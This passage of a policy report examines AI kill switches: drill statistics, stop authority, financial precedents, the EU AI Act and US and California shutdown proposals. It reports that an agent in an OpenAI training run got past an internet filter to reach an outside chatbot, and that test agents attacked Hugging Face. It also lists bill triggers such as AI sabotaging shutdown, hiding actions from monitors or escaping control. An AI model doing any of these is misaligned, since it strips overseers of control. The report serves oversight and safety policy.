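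After ten successful drills in a row, the shop can be 95% confident only that the switch fails less than about 26% of the time. To show that the failure rate is below 10%, the point at which an untested stop became too risky to use at full speed, it needs 29 successes in a row. Showing a rate below 5% takes 59. An automatic test every night on a spare copy of the agent would reach 59 in two months, so the live drills could be used to test people, logins and the real payment service. Even hundreds of successes would be evidence only about the kinds of stop that the shop has tried.

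Cloudflare began with exercises in small teams. On 7 April 2026, it held a drill across its engineering department, in which more than 200 people practised using the backup access. It has also formed a communications team that works beside the engineers during an incident and practises writing updates for customers. Cloudflare's account does not include how long people took or how many attempts failed, so it does not show how quickly the company would regain control.

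### Judging a vendor's switch

Some operators will buy their stop controls. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx says that somebody must be able to stop an agent immediately and "without a meeting". He adds that Checkmarx has for some time been building agents with the controls the NCSC recommends. This is a vendor's claim about its own work, and he gives no stopping times or test results.

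Heaton, who also sells advice on the subject, suggests that buyers ask how to turn the agent off, whose identity it uses, what it logs and which of the four network levels it runs at. The answers help, but a buyer can learn more from a trial. A product advertised as stopping an agent with one click might only close its chat window, end its process or revoke all its credentials. The shop can check by putting 20 test payments in the queue, pressing the button and counting how many the payment service completes.

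## Who may order a stop, and what laws require

Even if the switch passes this trial, somebody must have the authority to use it. Before the refund agent goes live, the shop should settle in writing who may stop it, on what evidence, whom they must tell, and who may restart it.

| Stop | Who may order it | Evidence needed | Whom to tell | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause refunds | The person on call | More than a 6% chance that a serious refund fault is real | Customer-service manager | The person on call and a colleague who did not build the release |
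| Stop the whole agent | The person on call | A disclosure of customer data, or an agent using credentials it should not have | Head of operations, privacy officer, model supplier | Head of operations, once engineers have found the cause |
| Stop every agent in the company | Head of operations or a named deputy | Signs that the fault has spread between agents | All managers and suppliers | Managing director, after a test of each agent |

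The person on call can pause refunds or stop the agent without asking a manager. If every refund were wrong, a 20-minute search for a manager would cost about $5,600. A restart can usually wait, so the shop can require a second opinion from someone with less reason to excuse the release.

Stopping the whole agent needs different evidence from pausing refunds. A 30-minute stop affects about 2,080 conversations and costs $10,400 at $5 each. A complete refund fault doesn't justify that, because it costs $8,300 in the same time and pausing refunds would end it. A disclosure of customers' addresses does justify stopping the whole agent. If the shop has European customers, it generally has 72 hours to report the disclosure to a data protection authority.

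Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on a trade site for risk managers, recommends defining triggers as events that staff can observe, such as a model acting outside its test environment. It also suggests naming a deputy for each decision-maker, which matters when an incident happens overnight.

### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI made this kind of decision twice in 2026, for models that were still in training. On 18 August, after the intrusion at Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold until 28 August.

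The September pause was wider. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents during the summer.

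OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. This is a weak condition, because outsiders can't measure a company's confidence and the company loses money while the pause lasts. A stronger condition would specify the tests that the safeguards must pass and require someone outside the company to run them. OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Anthropic had promised to do. Evaluators could check the safeguards, but access alone does not give them a say in when training restarts.

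### What each party can switch off

The shop controls only part of the system its agent depends on.

| Party | What it can switch off | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, for one account or for everyone | Copies that others have downloaded; payments already in the shop's queue |
| Cloud host | Machines, storage and connections in its own data centres | Copies running elsewhere |
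| Company using the agent | The agent's tools, credentials and queues | The same model at other companies |
| State | Whatever the law lets it order a company to stop | Companies outside its jurisdiction; agents whose operator it cannot identify |

The shop and its supplier should each know whom to call at the other in an emergency. If the developer cuts off the model, the refund agent stops too, perhaps without warning, so the shop's safe state has to work without the model.

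States already have some power to cut off access to a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that US export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models. However, export controls are meant to limit who may obtain a technology, and they do not require its developer to have a working way to stop it.

### Financial rules that already apply

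The law has long required brokers and trading firms to stop certain orders. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, for brokers that trade directly on a market or give customers access to one. A broker must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders whose price or size looks wrong, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The SEC enforced the rule against Knight Capital in 2013.

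Since 2018, the European Union has required any firm that trades by algorithm to have a *kill functionality*. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the rest. Compliance staff must either have access to the switch or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does. Trading venues can also cancel a firm's orders if the firm can't.

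The same regulation requires something like a canary deployment. Before a firm uses a new algorithm, it must set limits on the number of instruments traded, the value and number of orders, and the number of venues. Once a year, the firm must assess its systems and test them with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

Supervisors still find weak controls. The *2025 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* from FINRA, which supervises US brokers, described firms that relied on vendors' controls without understanding how they worked. In 2024, British regulators fined a Citigroup company £61.6 million over a mistake in May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before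 the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up containing 711 warnings without reading them all. Cancelling the order stopped the selling, but a hard limit on order size would have made that unnecessary.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a stop duty for *high-risk* systems. These include systems that help to select job applicants or assess people's credit. Four articles matter most here:

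- Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As appropriate, the overseers must be able to override a decision and to interrupt the system with "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state.
- Article 26 covers *deployers*, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think that normal use may create a serious risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.
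- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use.
- Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, those with *systemic risk*. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

The stop duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but an amendment delaying the duty came into force six days earlier, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

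Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025, but it doesn't mention a stop button. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine developers that don't comply. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk even in 2027, since refunds for online purchases are not among the listed uses. The shop still needs a kill switch, but the Act probably doesn't require one.

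### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the intrusion at Hugging Face, but the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion.

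The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and used computing power worth more than $100 million to develop it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users, and shut the model down. The bill would not cover the refund shop, but it might cover the shop's model supplier.

The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, and the government would have no direct shutdown control. The order could begin with slowing the service or disabling one function. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied.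 Officials would then check compliance by audit or inspection.

Before issuing an order, the secretary must determine that one of these incidents has occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
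- It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill does not count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test when they attacked another company. The bill supports that argument by defining red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing". An unreleased model may also fall outside the bill because it earns no revenue, although the secretary could change the definitions by rule.

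The bill has a procedure for challenging an order but none for lifting one. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to decide, and the request counts as refused if the secretary doesn't respond. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 days' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI, but about 15% of one day's revenue for a company that earns $50 billion. A very large company might therefore find it cheaper to keep its AI running while it fights the order in court.

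### Other proposals in Washington

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, and would let the developer decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that one objection can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy rejected that as a further delay. Paul's objection blocked the request, and the Senate did not vote on the bill itself.

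The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidelines for finding agents on an organisation's network, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An operator can't stop an agent it does not know about, so the bill addresses a problem that a kill switch does not solve. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced it on 9 September, and IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported that it had been introduced by 21 September.

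The Frontier Act, which WLRN also describes, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could apply to a model before its release, while the Kill Switch Act might not. In November, supporters of the Frontier Act updated it to add penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI. Three House members also outlined a separate SAFE AI Act that month, with its own emergency powers. Neither was law on 23 November.

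President Trump seems unlikely to sign any of these proposals into law. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that he considered existing powers adequate.

### California and the United Kingdom

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. On 18 September 2026, he signed an executive order that revived the idea. The order only told officials and experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, though some headlines gave the impression that it created a kill switch.

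Their report proposes letting the state order a developer to halt a model. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says this power is for cases where a company refuses to contain a system itself. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu report, gives the conditions for issuing and lifting an order. The table compares these recommendations with the federal bill.

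| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for an order | A listed incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| During a legal challenge | A request to reconsider does not suspend the order | The order applies unless a court suspends it |
| End of the order | No procedure | When the imminent danger has passed |
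| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours |
| Proof that the stop works | Official checks after an order | The developer demonstrates it in advance |

California's version deals with the restart question better and allows action before harm occurs, but officials would have to judge what counts as imminent. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the September order also raised the idea of an independent organisation verifying the switch on an ongoing basis. Such verification would be closer to the annual checks in finance than to a single demonstration.

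Such checks are worth little unless the auditors are independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor has said he will work with them from January. For now, a 2025 law requires developers of large models to report critical safety incidents, but CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that it covers only cases involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law could therefore not cover an intrusion that exposes data but injures nobody.

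The UK government has rejected an amendment on the subject. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced models.

### Should the law require a switch?

Supporters argue that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. In Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu cites systems that carry out financial transactions or control transport, and says US companies have no legal duty to keep a way to shut theirs down. A mandate would make developers build a kill switch before an emergency, and an emergency power would cover cases where a developer refused to use the switch.

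Critics doubt that the government could act in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately against intrusions. The Hugging Face case supports his view, because nobody could have told officials which company to order to stop until OpenAI was already stopping its tests. The duty to maintain and test a way to stop a system might have helped more than the power to order a stop.

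The duty would also cover only some models. When Lieu (2026) called for the bill to pass this year, he cited intrusions by "advanced closed-weight models", whose weights the developer keeps private. The duty makes sense for those models, but it does nothing about weights that anyone can download, and an order to stop a model would have to arrive before the model copied itself elsewhere.

A stop order could also disrupt services that depend on the model. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The Kill Switch Act's size limits would exempt them, but their software might run on a model that the government had ordered a developer to stop. The bill directs the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving services to a backup or an earlier version. Moving services helps only if customers have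 tested the replacement. If the refund shop had no replacement, a one-week stop would leave staff with 84,000 refund requests, or 2,800 hours of work at two minutes each.

Thierer also thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to use it well. The bill requires a proportionate response and a report to Congress and allows court review, but a company could lose weeks of business before a court ruled. California's proposal to lift an order once the danger has passed reduces this risk, and an automatic expiry date would reduce it further.

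He also warns that companies may meet the legal minimum and stop there, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". Citigroup had a different problem. Its controls fell short of what regulators required, and they fined the company for it. A legal duty does not ensure that controls work, which is a reason to test them regularly under realistic conditions.
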